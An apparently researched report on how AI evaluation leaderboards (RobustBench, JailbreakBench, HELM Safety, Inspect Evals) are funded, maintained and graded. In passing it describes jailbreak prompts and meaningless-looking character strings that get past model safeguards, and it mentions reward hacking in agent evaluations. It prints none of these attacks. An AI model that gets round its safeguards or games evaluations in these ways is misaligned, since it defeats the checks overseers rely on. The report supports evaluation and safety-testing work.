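RobustBench keeps its testing cheap partly by refusing some kinds of defence. It has three rules:

- A small change to the picture must generally produce some change in the model's output, because most of the attacks use those changes to decide which way to push each pixel.
- The model must process the same picture in the same way every time, with no randomness.
- The model must not run a search procedure on each picture before answering.

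Defences that break these rules often make the standard attacks fail without being much safer. To test one properly, an expert has to design an attack specifically for it, which takes a lot of time. *RobustBench* argues that the restrictions make the leaderboard "meaningful and sustainable", but acknowledges that they could bias research away from the excluded approaches.

Excluding some kinds of defence seems like the right tradeoff for a project without paid staff. If the maintainers accepted every kind, they would have to do the expert work for each one or publish scores they didn't trust. But a good defence of an excluded kind can't get a score, and readers of the leaderboard won't see it.

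The maintainers also use a warning to decide which entries need expert attention. AutoAttack's last attack lacks the information about the model's internals that the other three use, so it shouldn't normally find much that they missed. If it lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points, the software shows a warning that the score may be too high. When the paper came out, the only entry with this warning was the defence whose score eventually fell to 7.4%.

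The leaderboard's narrow scope is a bigger limitation for anyone interested in safety. Real attackers aren't limited to changing each pixel by 8. They might put a sticker on a road sign, for example. RobustBench has separate tables for a second way of measuring small changes and for ordinary damage such as fog, but the team warned that a good result doesn't guarantee a model is safe in use.

In 2021 the team hoped to widen the scope and listed possible additions, including attacks that alter only a patch of the image, defences that adapt while in use, and other subjects such as malware detection. By August 2025 the project's news page listed one extension, a set of more realistic kinds of image damage added in May 2022. The submission instructions still covered the same three image collections and three types of alteration.

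So the volunteers maintained the existing tables but built little that was new. Lack of time may not be the only reason, since the team had said it would add only attack types that the research community widely accepted.

### Who pays for the maintainers' time

"Volunteer" here means nobody has a salary specifically for running RobustBench. The paper's acknowledgements list general research support for four of its eight authors. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, both then at the University of Tübingen, had funding from the German research ministry and the DFG, Germany's main research funder. Vikash Sehwag and Prateek Mittal of Princeton University had funding from the US National Science Foundation, the US Army and Navy research offices, and two Princeton-linked funds. The acknowledgements don't describe any of these awards as money for the benchmark. An August 2025 index of the *RobustBench*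 code repository shows no links for donations or sponsorship.

Research grants therefore paid for the upkeep indirectly, by employing people who had their own reasons to do it. Croce already maintained a leaderboard for AutoAttack, and RobustBench grew out of that leaderboard and later replaced it. An up-to-date leaderboard also gave the team something to compare new attacks and defences with. This incentive lasts only while the maintainers keep working on the same subject.

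The index gives a picture of the project five years after it began:

| Measure | As of 31 August 2025 |
|---|---|
| Last change to the code | 31 March 2025 |
| Newest papers on the leaderboard | 2024 |
| Active maintainers | 2 |
| Open issues | 6 |
| Average time to close an issue | 66 days (5 closed) |
| Average time to close a pull request | 73 days (3 closed) |

The waiting times come from only three pull requests. Two took 24 days on average, so the third must have taken nearly six months. That is a long wait for a student who wants her result on the leaderboard before a conference deadline, but it is a less serious problem for the leaderboard itself, because the models it lists don't change.

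The two active maintainers' accounts are in the names of Croce and Edoardo Debenedetti, another of the original authors. These accounts sent ten of the 15 pull requests that the index breaks down by author, though it doesn't record who approved each change. The separate repository for the RobustBench website has had six contributors. If Croce and Debenedetti both stopped maintaining RobustBench, somebody else would have to learn the code before making the next repair.

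Volunteers expanded the model collections considerably before the quiet period. The main CIFAR-10 collection of downloadable models grew from 39 in 2021 to 76 in the *RobustBench* listing of August 2025, and the equivalent ImageNet collection grew from 5 to 30. People were also still downloading the installable package, about 2,100 times in a month.

It is harder to say why no paper from 2025 had appeared by the end of that August. The maintainers may have had less time, or researchers may have sent them fewer models, perhaps because many had moved on to language models. With six issues open, there probably wasn't a large backlog of submissions, which makes the second explanation a little more likely. More than a year has passed since then, so the project may have revived or stopped.

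### JailbreakBench and models behind APIs

Five of RobustBench's eight authors, including Croce and Debenedetti, also worked on JailbreakBench, a 2024 safety benchmark for language models. It has 100 harmful requests, and its leaderboard records how often models comply when given jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around their safeguards. Much of its approach comes from RobustBench, including public code, a public set of tasks, and results submitted by researchers.

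The models are harder for volunteers to look after. JailbreakBench started with four: Vicuna and Llama 2, which anyone can download, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which run on OpenAI's computers. Checking a result on the OpenAI models means paying for each query, and once OpenAI retires a version, nobody outside the company can repeat the test. HELM, a university-run collection of benchmarks, also depends on company APIs.

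Grading also takes more work than checking whether a model has labeled an image correctly, because JailbreakBench needs a judge model to decide whether a reply is harmful. The team chose Llama 3, which people can download and keep, so it can't become unavailable as TruthfulQA's original judges did.

The public jailbreaks go out of date as well, since developers learn to block them. AutoAttack avoids this by calculating a new attack for every classifier. JailbreakBench needs researchers to keep inventing and submitting new jailbreaks, and somebody to run them on new models.

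RobustBench's survival is therefore weak evidence that volunteers can maintain a leaderboard for models behind APIs, and it is uncertain how well volunteers have kept JailbreakBench's leaderboard up to date. AgentDojo, a SafeBench winner, is a closer comparison because Debenedetti is its lead author and its leaderboard includes models available only through APIs. However, the US institute and Inspect Evals have helped its team with upkeep.

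## HELM, run by a university centre and now in maintenance mode

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) started with far more support than RobustBench or JailbreakBench. It had a university centre to run it, money from Google, and free use of several companies' models. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) launched it in November 2022, and it grew into a family of leaderboards, one of which covers safety. On 1 June 2026 HELM formally entered maintenance mode, which means it stays online but nobody actively develops it.

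### The promise of a living benchmark

Before HELM, each developer chose which tests to report, so outsiders often couldn't compare two models. Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model, for example, had no test in common. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) tested 30 models from 12 organisations under the same conditions. It used 42 scenarios, each a task in a particular setting, such as summarising news articles or detecting toxic comments. It measured up to seven qualities on 16 core scenarios, including accuracy, fairness, bias and toxicity. Separate tests covered disinformation and the copying of copyrighted text.

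The team called HELM a "living benchmark" and intended to keep adding scenarios, metrics and models. It was already slightly out of date when it launched. Bommasani, Liang and Lee (2022) acknowledged in *Language Models are Changing AI* that Meta had released a new model the day before, and that AI21 Labs and Cohere had released newer ones in the week before launch.

The first round took 4,939 runs, each testing one model on one scenario. Commercial API fees came to $38,001, and the openly available models used about 19,500 hours of graphics-processor time. At $2 an hour, the rental price assumed for RobustBench, that time would cost $39,000, bringing the total to about $77,000, or $2,570 per model. API fees ranged from $85 for one OpenAI model to $10,926 for the largest model from AI21 Labs. These figures don't include staff costs, and HELM took a team of 50 a year to build.

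HELM was updated after its launch. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023), a study of how to make such testing cheaper, used scores for 37 models from one version of HELM and for seven new models from the next. But the original benchmark, now called HELM Classic, had its last release exactly a year after the launch, on a date that *HELM Benchmark*, a systems-analysis.ru wiki article that tracks the releases, gives as 17 November 2023.

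### What the redesigns cut

In December 2023 the Stanford team replaced HELM Classic, which they now found "quite heavyweight", with a smaller benchmark of ten scenarios. Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *HELM Lite*, list five cuts:

| What they cut | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Two of the three repeats with different worked examples in the prompt | Individual results become less precise, but the overall results should stay stable |
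| Repeats with altered wording, to test robustness and fairness | The results closely followed accuracy |
| Calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right) | Many newer models' APIs don't reveal the necessary probabilities |
| Perplexity (how well a model predicts existing text) | The same problem with APIs, plus technical difficulties with long documents |
| MS MARCO, a test of searching for information | Very expensive to run |

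Cost is the stated reason for only the last cut, though the first two also saved a lot of computing. Calibration and perplexity, by contrast, were dropped because model interfaces changed. A larger budget would not have brought them back for models whose makers had stopped providing the numbers needed to calculate them.

The team used some of the savings to add medicine, law and translation, but used only small samples of these tests. For example, HELM Lite includes five of LegalBench's 162 tasks, and no scenario has more than 1,000 items. HELM Lite has no safety tests, which Liang and colleagues left to a separate benchmark they were developing with MLCommons, an industry consortium.

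The team also had to adapt HELM Lite to a change in how people used models. Its prompts give a model five worked examples and require a short answer in the same format. Newer models, trained as chat assistants, tended to add explanations that the scoring code marked as wrong. The team added extra instructions to the prompts for some of these models, with partial success. GPT-4 Turbo still ranked below the older GPT-4 because it followed the instructions less well.

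The headline score was also hard to compare over time. It was a "mean win rate", the share of other models that a model beats, averaged over the scenarios. A model that beats 15 of 20 other models has a win rate of 75%. If the maintainers add five stronger models, its win rate drops to 60%, even though its answers haven't changed.

A third general benchmark followed in March 2025. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Capabilities* (2025) describes a curated set with one scenario for each ability. The team again limited costs by sampling, and took 1,000 of roughly 12,000 questions from one knowledge test. But two of the five scenarios now needed judge models, which earlier tests with short, fixed answers had mostly avoided. According to systems-analysis.ru, the main leaderboards had these lifespans:

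| Leaderboard | First release | Last release | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Classic | November 2022 | 17 November 2023 | 12 months |
| HELM Lite | December 2023 | 10 January 2025 | Almost 13 months |
| HELM Safety | November 2024 | 24 November 2025 | Just over 12 months |
| HELM Capabilities | March 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 8 months |

HELM's leaderboards each received new results for little more than a year at most. The Stanford team kept HELM up to date largely by replacing its benchmarks, which is reasonable when old tests become too easy. But scores on HELM Lite and HELM Capabilities aren't comparable, so readers can't use them to follow progress from 2023 to 2025.

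### HELM Safety and its judges

*HELM Safety* put five existing benchmarks on one leaderboard, starting with 24 models. Developers were reporting results on different safety tests, or on none, and Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues wanted every major model to have a public score on the same tests.

| Benchmark | Full size | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 58,492 questions | Whether a model relies on social stereotypes |
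| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 requests | Whether it declines plainly harmful requests |
| HarmBench | 321 requests | Whether it declines harmful requests such as writing a phishing email |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 38,961 attacks | Whether it resists people trying to draw out harmful replies |
| XSTest | 450 requests | Whether it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones that sound alarming |

BBQ is multiple choice, so the software can grade it by checking the answer. On the other four benchmarks, two judge models grade each reply, and the score is the average of their grades. The judges are the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. Both are also among the 24 models on the leaderboard, so they grade their own replies. Using a second judge from a different company only halves the effect of any favouritism.

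The team chose these two judges partly because other models sometimes refused to grade harmful text, as a model with strict safety training may do. To compare candidates, the team had each one grade replies to HarmBench from DBRX, a model that gave many harmful answers. GPT-4o graded all of them. Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro graded 99.8%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded only 72.8%.

A judge is most likely to refuse to grade the most harmful replies, so these gaps can skew a model's score. Suppose a model gives 60 harmless replies and 40 harmful ones, so its score should be 60%. If the judge refuses to grade 27 of the harmful replies and the software ignores them, the score becomes 60 out of 73, or 82%, and the model looks much safer than it is.

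A judge's refusal rate also depends on the task. Kaiyom and colleagues cite another team's test in which models labelled toxic content, where GPT-4o refused 2% of the time and Llama 3.1 405B refused 34.4%. On the DBRX replies, however, Llama never refused, and its few failures were all grades in the wrong format. Maintainers therefore need to test a new judge on their own benchmark's replies before relying on it, and to test the format in which it returns grades. The Stanford team tried several formats and found that enclosing each part of the grade in labelled tags, like those in HTML, caused the fewest errors.

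OpenAI could retire this version of GPT-4o, as it did the engine behind TruthfulQA's original judges. The maintainers would then need a new second judge, and scores from before and after the change might not be comparable. The Llama judge can't disappear in the same way, but it is too large for most academics to run without a hosting company.

Even a small difference between judges could change the ranking. At launch, Claude 3 Haiku scored 91.3% on HarmBench and GPT-4 Turbo scored 89.8%. If the replacement for GPT-4o gave grades 4 percentage points lower on average, scores would fall by 2 points, because it is one of two judges. A new model that behaved exactly like Claude 3 Haiku would then score 89.3% and rank below GPT-4 Turbo, whose score included grades from the more lenient GPT-4o.

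The maintainers would have three main options:

- They could use Llama's grades alone. This requires no new grading for old entries if the separate grades are on file, but every score then depends on a single model.
- They could have the new judge regrade all the old replies. HELM publishes its models' replies, so nobody would have to run the old models again.
- They could freeze the old table and start a new version, which is cheap but breaks the comparison with earlier models.

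Regrading is probably the best of these options while a leaderboard is active, but it is a moderately large job. The last release of HELM Safety has 81 models, and SimpleSafetyTests, HarmBench and XSTest have 871 items between them, so regrading those three in full would take about 70,500 grades. AnthropicRedTeam would add more. Maintainers would first need to check the new judge, for instance with the frozen set of sample replies that *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* recommends.

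High scores were a problem from the start. Kaiyom and colleagues saw signs of saturation among the top models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet already scored 98.1% on HarmBench, the hardest of the five benchmarks. Stanford AIMS Lab's archive page for SimpleSafetyTests, which holds results from the last release, now lists that benchmark as saturated. SimpleSafetyTests can still reveal a bad failure. At launch, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B both agreed to write an email persuading strangers to send money, though they refused every other request in the set.

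The team made HarmBench harder by adding strings of characters that look meaningless to a person but can get past a model's safeguards. Across nine models, scores fell by 25.9% on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped from 98.1% to 87.9%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 63.3% to 28.1%. This kind of refresh costs much less than writing new requests, but developers can learn to block the strings, as they can with JailbreakBench's public attacks.

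**Adding new models.** HELM Safety received frequent updates for a year. On the server of Stanford NLP, the university's language-processing group, version 1.1.0 is dated 6 February 2025 and version 1.7.0 is dated 19 May. The last version, 1.17.0, came out on 24 November. If the team didn't skip any version numbers, it released 17 updates in about 54 weeks, or roughly one every three weeks. The number of models grew from 24 to 81, so the team added at least 57. The hypothetical benchmark in the cost model adds only 20 a year.

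Alongside these additions, the team regularly made small repairs to the shared software. In one version, described in Stanford CRFM's *Releases*, they changed how HELM handles replies blocked by Google's content filter, updated the code that loads two datasets, and added instructions for Claude 3 on multiple-choice questions. A later version fixed how the website displays missing grades from judges, according to *Crfm-helm*, a listing of the package by the software-security company Safety. The project's size added to this work. HELM's code repository had 296 open issues around the launch of HELM Lite, according to the software index ecosyste.ms. By comparison, RobustBench had six in August 2025.

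### Who paid for HELM

The 2022 study had two main funders. Google gave money through a partnership with the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), the larger institute to which CRFM belongs. The other was AI2050, a philanthropic programme then at Schmidt Futures, whose Mark Greaves later helped judge SafeBench. Companies also gave help in kind, and later projects had different supporters:

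| Project | Support named at its launch |
|---|---|
| Original study, 2022 | Money from Google and AI2050; credits from AI21 Labs, Cohere and OpenAI; access from Anthropic and Microsoft; computing from Together |
| HELM Lite, 2023 | Credits from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and AI21 Labs; credits from Together for the open models |
| HELM Safety, 2024 | None |
| HELM Long Context, September 2025 | Money from HAI's Industrial Affiliate Program; research collaboration with LVMH |
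| HELM Arabic, December 2025 | Collaboration with Arabic.AI |

The donated credits came from companies whose models HELM was ranking. That gives the maintainers a reason to stay on good terms with those companies, although publishing every prompt and reply makes it harder to favour a donor unnoticed. The credits also can't be used to pay the engineer who updates the software and investigates strange results.

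The two leaderboards from late 2025 show what outside partners wanted. HELM Long Context, a project with the luxury-goods group LVMH, tests whether models can use very long documents. It covers 11 models on five tasks of 100 items each. Its ranking was very similar to the one on HELM Capabilities, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so someone who only wanted to know which model was strongest would have learned little from it. The leaderboard did show how much room for improvement remained, since the best score on one retrieval task was only 25.6%.

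HELM Arabic has a clearer conflict of interest. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) presents a leaderboard, "produced in collaboration with" the company Arabic.AI, that covers seven Arabic-language tests, including one on safety. Arabic.AI's LLM-X model came first overall and on six of the seven tests. The announcement doesn't mention whether Arabic.AI paid for the work. The team switched off extended reasoning in models where it was optional and left out models that always use it, so some strong competitors may be missing. The tests were already established, and anyone can inspect the replies or repeat the runs, but a regulator would have good reason to want a repeat by someone without a stake in the result.

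This record fits the idea that sponsors pay for new leaderboards and leave upkeep to others. The named support is for launches, and HELM's maintainers have not named a funder for the 17 updates to HELM Safety. This is only limited evidence, because maintainers thank sponsors in announcements but rarely in routine updates, and a centre can use general funds or leftover credits without telling anyone. Someone clearly did pay for a year of frequent updates, even if only through CRFM's salaries. Sponsored projects can also help with upkeep indirectly by paying for improvements to the software that all the leaderboards share.

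Stanford NLP's public file listing for version 1.7.0 of HELM Safety includes a file named "costs", but at two bytes it is too small to hold any useful figures.

The group that maintained HELM was probably much smaller than the one that built it, since most of the 50 people listed on the original study don't appear on the later announcements. Yifan Mai is an author of the original study and of the announcements for HELM Lite, HELM Safety, HELM Capabilities and HELM Arabic. Percy Liang is an author of all of these except HELM Arabic. However, author lists don't show who ran the new models every three weeks.

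CRFM also tried to reduce the cost of each run. In June 2025 Stanford CRFM added adaptive testing, which chooses questions to suit the model, much as some computerised school exams do. It relies on the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A question is most informative when its difficulty equals the model's ability, which gives the model a 50% chance of answering correctly. Very easy and very hard questions reveal less because the outcome is predictable. The team estimated difficulties for more than 78,000 questions using results from 183 models. In a demonstration with Llama 3.1 8B on a dataset of online comments, adaptive testing estimated the model's ability more accurately over the first 200 questions than random selection did. That would make each update cheaper to run, but it wouldn't reduce the time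 someone spends repairing the connection to a model's API.

### The policy of 1 June 2026

HELM's official leaderboards stopped changing about six months before the announcement. HELM Safety and HELM Capabilities were last updated in November 2025, and HELM Arabic appeared in December. Work on the software continued into the spring, and the final version before maintenance mode is dated 30 April (Stanford CRFM, *crfm-helm 0.5.16*, 2026).

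Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* sets out what users can now expect:

- Volunteers maintain HELM "on a best-effort basis", with no fixed schedule for releases.
- The code and existing leaderboards stay available.
- Nobody will add new features to the software or new evaluations to the leaderboards.
- Many scenarios and models depend on outside APIs and may break when those change or when companies retire models, so users should test them first.
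- Maintainers may fix significant bugs and answer questions when they have time.
- They can no longer actively support research collaborations.

The policy attributes the end of collaborations to "the lack of bandwidth", meaning the maintainers' lack of time. It gives no separate reason for ending new evaluations and doesn't mention money. Maintainers can run short of time because a centre can't afford to hire, an experienced engineer leaves, or researchers become more interested in something else. HELM's history doesn't show which of these happened.

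Volunteers will still accept some outside contributions, including support for well-known new models, important scenarios, and fixes for API changes and serious bugs. Contributors must first open an issue and wait for a reply, and the maintainers will close any code change that skips this step. This protects their time, since a careless contribution can take longer to review than to write.

Someone can still add a 2026 model to HELM's code, run HELM Safety on it and publish the results elsewhere, but the model will not appear on the official table. RobustBench's volunteers, by contrast, continued to accept new entries. Their job was easier because submitters paid for the first test and a second cost little. Adding a model to HELM Safety means paying to run it and two AI judges, then checking that neither judge has refused to grade.

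Announcing the change was useful because HELM users know that no update is coming, whereas readers of the Cybench scores on TakeOverBench had only a note that the table was six months old. Stanford CRFM also directs people who need active support to other evaluation software. The project's front page, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, has the notice at the top but still describes leaderboards that the team maintains with results from "recent models".

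### What remains usable

HELM's code has an open licence, so anyone can copy it and develop their own version, known as a fork. People who plan to maintain a public fork should discuss it with the maintainers first, and they can't claim that Stanford endorses it. A fork would come with working software but not the credits, the staff or the official leaderboard. Anyone who used one to extend HELM Safety would also face the judge problem, because they would need continued access to the same version of GPT-4o or would have to regrade the old replies before adding new scores to the same table. The official leaderboard avoids this problem only because its maintainers have stopped adding models.

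Parts of the older benchmarks will be harder to run. HELM Classic originally measured toxicity with Perspective API, which shuts down at the end of 2026. Many of the models from 2022 are no longer available, so the stored replies are the only way to check or regrade their results.

Those replies have already been useful beyond the leaderboards. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* used HELM's published scores for 44 models, which avoided paying for new runs. Adaptive testing also depended on years of stored results. The drawback of open test items is that models can be trained on them. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes "cheating" models built for the study by training on the test questions from all ten HELM Lite scenarios. Anyone who runs a new model on those old questions has to consider whether it was trained on them.

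Stanford AIMS Lab has copied at least some HELM Safety results into an archive. Its copy of the SimpleSafetyTests results covers 81 models and 100 requests, with scores for individual replies. The scores run from 0 to 1 and keep the judges' in-between ratings. The archive includes a note that HELM ran the test without a system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request), while the benchmark's creators tested each model under two system-prompt conditions. Without that note, a reader might treat the two sets of scores as comparable. The archive lists the data's licence as unknown, so anyone who wants to republish the results would first have to find out whether they may.

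## Inspect Evals, paid maintenance of many benchmarks at once

HELM's users now have to look elsewhere for active support. Inspect Evals has offered it since January 2025 through pooled maintenance, in which one paid team keeps many benchmarks by other authors working. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which makes the Inspect software, announced the launch of Inspect Evals on 13 November 2024. AISI built the collection with the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre, and Arcadia Impact, a London organisation that AISI pays to maintain it.

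Before then, organisations often wrote their own private versions of the same benchmark. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, Allaire (2024) blamed this for duplicated work, a lack of peer review and less testing than people wanted. Agent benchmarks had been especially slow to set up, and the new collection let anyone run several of them with a single command. By September 2025 it held more than 90 evaluations, the project's term for ready-to-run benchmarks. Its users included AISI, the testing organisation METR, the research organisation RAND and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

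CAISI based its version of Cybench on the one in Inspect Evals, according to a statement that Michael Schmatz of AISI wrote for a funding appeal Arcadia Impact posted on Manifund in 2025. The same engineering work therefore served two governments, and a mistake in it could have reached both. The maintainers Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) warn in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* that a central collection can spread errors and become a single point of failure.

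HELM also put many benchmarks in one harness, but its team ran the models and published the scores. Users of Inspect Evals mostly run the models themselves, so the maintainers spend their money mainly on staff.

### How a benchmark joins the collection

Until May 2026, people added a benchmark to Inspect Evals by porting it, which means rewriting its code to work with Inspect. Abbas and colleagues describe this process during the project's first eight months, when the collection passed 70 evaluations. The maintainers kept a list of candidates and scored each one on how hard it would be to port. They preferred well-cited benchmarks from major laboratories or universities, with published results to compare against and tasks that were still difficult for leading models. They also preferred tests of agents to simple question-and-answer tests.

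These preferences make sense for a small team, but as a result pooled maintenance mostly helps benchmarks that are already successful. For example, the Inspect Evals catalogue includes at least four of the eight SafeBench winners, though it has only 5 of the 16 tasks from one of them, SAD. A little-known benchmark whose author no longer works on it is unlikely to be added.

Groups of five to ten volunteer engineers wrote many of the ports, each group working for five weeks under one project manager. A volunteer first wrote a plan covering the benchmark's scope, its scoring and how she would check the result, then wrote the code after the manager and another volunteer had reviewed the plan. Volunteers worked in pairs and ran part of each other's benchmarks. Automated tests checked the tools and the scoring code, and a person read the records of some runs to confirm that a strong model or a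 human could complete the tasks.

The last check was to run a leading model on the port and compare its score with the published one. The two had to agree to within 5%, and the maintainers investigated if they didn't. Mismatches were fairly common, because details such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are, often hadn't been published. GPT-4o's scores on AgentDojo, for example, differ by 16 percentage points between the original and the Inspect version.

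Cost limited how well this check worked. Contributors ran the whole benchmark if they could, but often stopped at $100 of model use or at 10% to 20% of the items. If a model gets half the items right, its score on a random sample of 100 has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so even a perfect port would miss the published score by more than 5 points about a third of the time. A faulty port could also pass by luck. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that small samples add noise and can miss rare but important cases.

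Repeating the test is another way to reduce noise, and the maintainers use a rule to decide when to stop. They take 100 random questions, run the model on each one 10 times, and look for a number of repeats, K, that satisfies

average variance within a question / K ≪ variance between questions

Variance within a question comes from the model answering the same question differently each time. Variance between questions comes from some questions being harder than others, and repeats can't reduce it. With invented figures of 0.10 for within-question variance and 0.15 for between-question variance, running each question five times and averaging the results reduces the within-question variance to 0.02. Further repeats would add cost but little accuracy. A contributor with only $100 should usually spend it on untested questions before repeating any, because new questions reduce the error from both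 sources.

The paper also recommends comparing models question by question to learn more from the same runs. Suppose model A answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and model B answers 70. If an analyst treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 22 points, so the models might be equally good. But suppose B fails every question that A fails, plus ten more. Comparing the answers question by question then shrinks the interval to between 4 and 16 points, and A is clearly better. This method costs nothing extra if somebody has kept the individual answers.

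### What users found wrong

Porting is only part of the work. In September 2025 the maintainers asked users for feedback and received detailed replies from six people at AISI and two at CAISI. Arcadia Impact summarised the faults they reported:

- Some evaluations crashed because of errors in the port.
- Others ran to the end but produced a misleading score, because a tool was badly configured or because nobody had noticed reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score points without doing the task.
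- Some of the original datasets contained poor items.
- Updates to outside software broke evaluations or changed how they worked.

The misleading scores are probably the most dangerous of these faults, since a crash is at least obvious. In the agent version of the bank-message test, for example, the agent has an email account. If its email tool is broken, the agent can't send the fraudulent message even if it tries, and a poorly designed scoring rule would record that as safe behaviour.

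The software updates were harder to prevent. When Hugging Face released version 4.0.0 of one of its libraries, some evaluations stopped working entirely. An engineer on a pooled team who finds the fix for one evaluation can apply it to the others. But many evaluations were exposed to the same update because they shared one software package.

Because of these faults, users had been running their own checks before trusting a port. Inspect Evals was supposed to end this duplicated work, so the savings from pooling depend on the quality of the ports as well as their number. Users also wanted to change an evaluation's settings without editing its code, and to run hundreds of copies at once. Few academics would have planned for either, since they didn't write their benchmarks for governments testing a model before its release.

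Maintenance cannot solve some problems. For example, the MATH benchmark's dataset went offline after Art of Problem Solving, a maths education company, sent a copyright notice.

Volunteers can still submit repairs to existing evaluations. Under Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide*, they should describe the fault publicly, write tests for the new code and run the repaired evaluation on a few items. If the change could affect scores, they must also give the evaluation a new version number. A language model reviews the repair first, and a human reviewer should follow within a couple of days. The maintainers encourage people to use AI coding tools, which may make repairs cheaper to write, but a person still has to review and test the code before submitting it.

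### Response times and staff

Users and contributors had complained about slow replies, so the maintainers aimed to respond to bug reports within three days, usually with a fix. For proposed code changes, they aimed to give a first response within three days and later responses within 24 hours. Some well-known users also sent urgent requests that needed attention within about a day.

According to Arcadia Impact, past data showed that the team needed at least 68 hours of engineering time to meet these targets more than 80% of the time, not counting urgent requests or growing demand. In September 2025 it expected to have less than 45 hours, about two thirds of the minimum. The appeal doesn't give the period these hours cover, but they are probably weekly, since the equivalent of 1.2 full-time employees comes to 48 hours in a 40-hour week.

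The shortage followed a contract negotiation with AISI. Arcadia had asked to grow the team from 1.5 to 3.0 FTE, but it shrank to 1.2 FTE because AISI's budget was limited and the contract price now had to include 20% value-added tax. AISI advised Arcadia to look for additional funding elsewhere.

| Position | Staff | Budget, September to November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new contract | 1.5 FTE | Not applicable |
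| Arcadia's request to AISI | 3.0 FTE | Not published |
| AISI contract alone | 1.2 FTE | £53,000 |
| AISI contract plus $50,000 in donations | About 3.0 FTE | £90,000 |

Between January 2025 and the appeal, Arcadia delivered work worth about £110,000, or roughly £14,000 a month. The figure is approximate because the first contract included some related work. The full cost was higher, because Arcadia paid for some management and a cost-estimation study from its own budget.

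The larger budget would pay for six people, only one of them full time. One of the part-time engineers also worked for an Australian bank, another had a contract with Anthropic, and a third was studying for an honours degree. The six people's planned hours total 109 to 133 a week, which fits the estimate of 3.0 FTE. Hiring people part time keeps costs flexible and brings in experienced engineers who might not take a full-time post. It also makes it easier for the team's members to leave, since most of them have other work.

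Contributors reported better experiences than the warnings might suggest. One said that reviews usually arrived within 24 hours, and another said that five of his six code changes were reviewed within three business days. But these accounts come from supporting statements that Arcadia had requested, and people who had waited weeks for a reply were less likely to write a statement. The statements also predate the expected cut.

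### What one evaluation costs

The full team would cost £90,000 a quarter, or £360,000 a year. Across 90 evaluations, that is £4,000 each per year, or about $5,400 at the exchange rate implied by the appeal. In the hypothetical cost model, a single benchmark takes a fifth of an engineer's time, which costs $24,000 a year.

Pooling is cheaper mainly because no single benchmark needs a full-time engineer. Inspect Evals would have one thirtieth of a full-time post per evaluation, or about 80 minutes a week. A multiple-choice test might need no work for months, which leaves more time for an agent benchmark with a complicated simulated environment.

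The £4,000 also covers adding new evaluations, so maintaining the existing ones costs less than that. But the figure is too low in other ways, because it excludes volunteers' unpaid work, the model runs that users pay for themselves, and the writing of new tasks. Without new tasks, the maintainers can keep Cybench running, but it will still be too easy for the newest models.

A funder who cares only about safety would also be paying to maintain benchmarks of general abilities. Fewer than a third of the roughly 110 entries in the Inspect Evals catalogue are in the categories for safeguards, cybersecurity and scheming, although a few safety tests appear under other headings. Most of the rest test abilities such as coding, mathematics and reading, though safety researchers use some of these to check that a new model is set up properly.

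With the AISI contract alone, the budget would be about £2,400 per evaluation per year. Arcadia said it would then have to either cut engineering, which would bring most reviews and bug fixes close to a halt, or lose much of the management that coordinated users and staff. Arcadia was asking for money, so it had a reason to make the consequences sound serious. But given the gap between 45 and 68 hours, slower repairs seem likely whichever it chose.

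### Dependence on AISI

AISI used Inspect Evals heavily, which gave it a better reason than goodwill to pay for maintenance. Its staff knew which evaluations were failing and could ask for the repairs they needed. The new technical lead had also worked at AISI. One AISI engineer wrote that reports from Inspect Evals users had helped improve Inspect itself, which also benefited the institute.

The appeal names CAISI, METR and RAND as users but mentions no money from them. This is the free-rider problem again, with a government as the one user who cares enough to pay. The arrangement works as long as AISI's own needs justify the cost, but AISI has no obvious reason to pay for a repair that only an American user wants.

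AISI's £53,000 contract also covered only three months, and a budget decision inside the institute was enough to reduce the team. Arcadia depends on AISI for other work too, including an eight-person alignment team that began with AISI funding (Draganov and Robertson, 2026, *learnings from starting an ai safety research team*). If AISI's budget fell sharply, Arcadia could lose funding for both teams at once and would have less of its own money to cover the loss.

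AISI's political position has become less secure. The charity Founders Pledge warns in *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) that support for the UK's AI safety institutions has weakened under the current government and that they "could be dismantled quickly". It was explaining a $100,000 grant to defend those institutions, so it had reason to stress the danger, and it doesn't report a cut to AISI. Even so, a project with one main customer needs a reserve or a second source of income, and Inspect Evals had neither in September 2025.

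### The $50,000 bridge

Arcadia asked donors for $50,000 in bridge funding, short-term money that keeps a project running until it finds longer-term funding. It planned to use the three months to restore its response times, improve the evaluations and look for a wider range of funders.

Donors provided the full amount. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research gave $10,000 and the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda gave the last $20,000. Both were regrantors, people who distribute a budget provided by Manifund. The other $20,000 came from donors who aren't named in the public comments.

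Hobbhahn and Nanda both thought a larger funder should take over. Hobbhahn said the work deserved "hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars in support". He runs an organisation that tests models, so he knows the work well but also stands to benefit from it. Nanda said evaluations weren't his field and that he was relying partly on the endorsements and the list of users.

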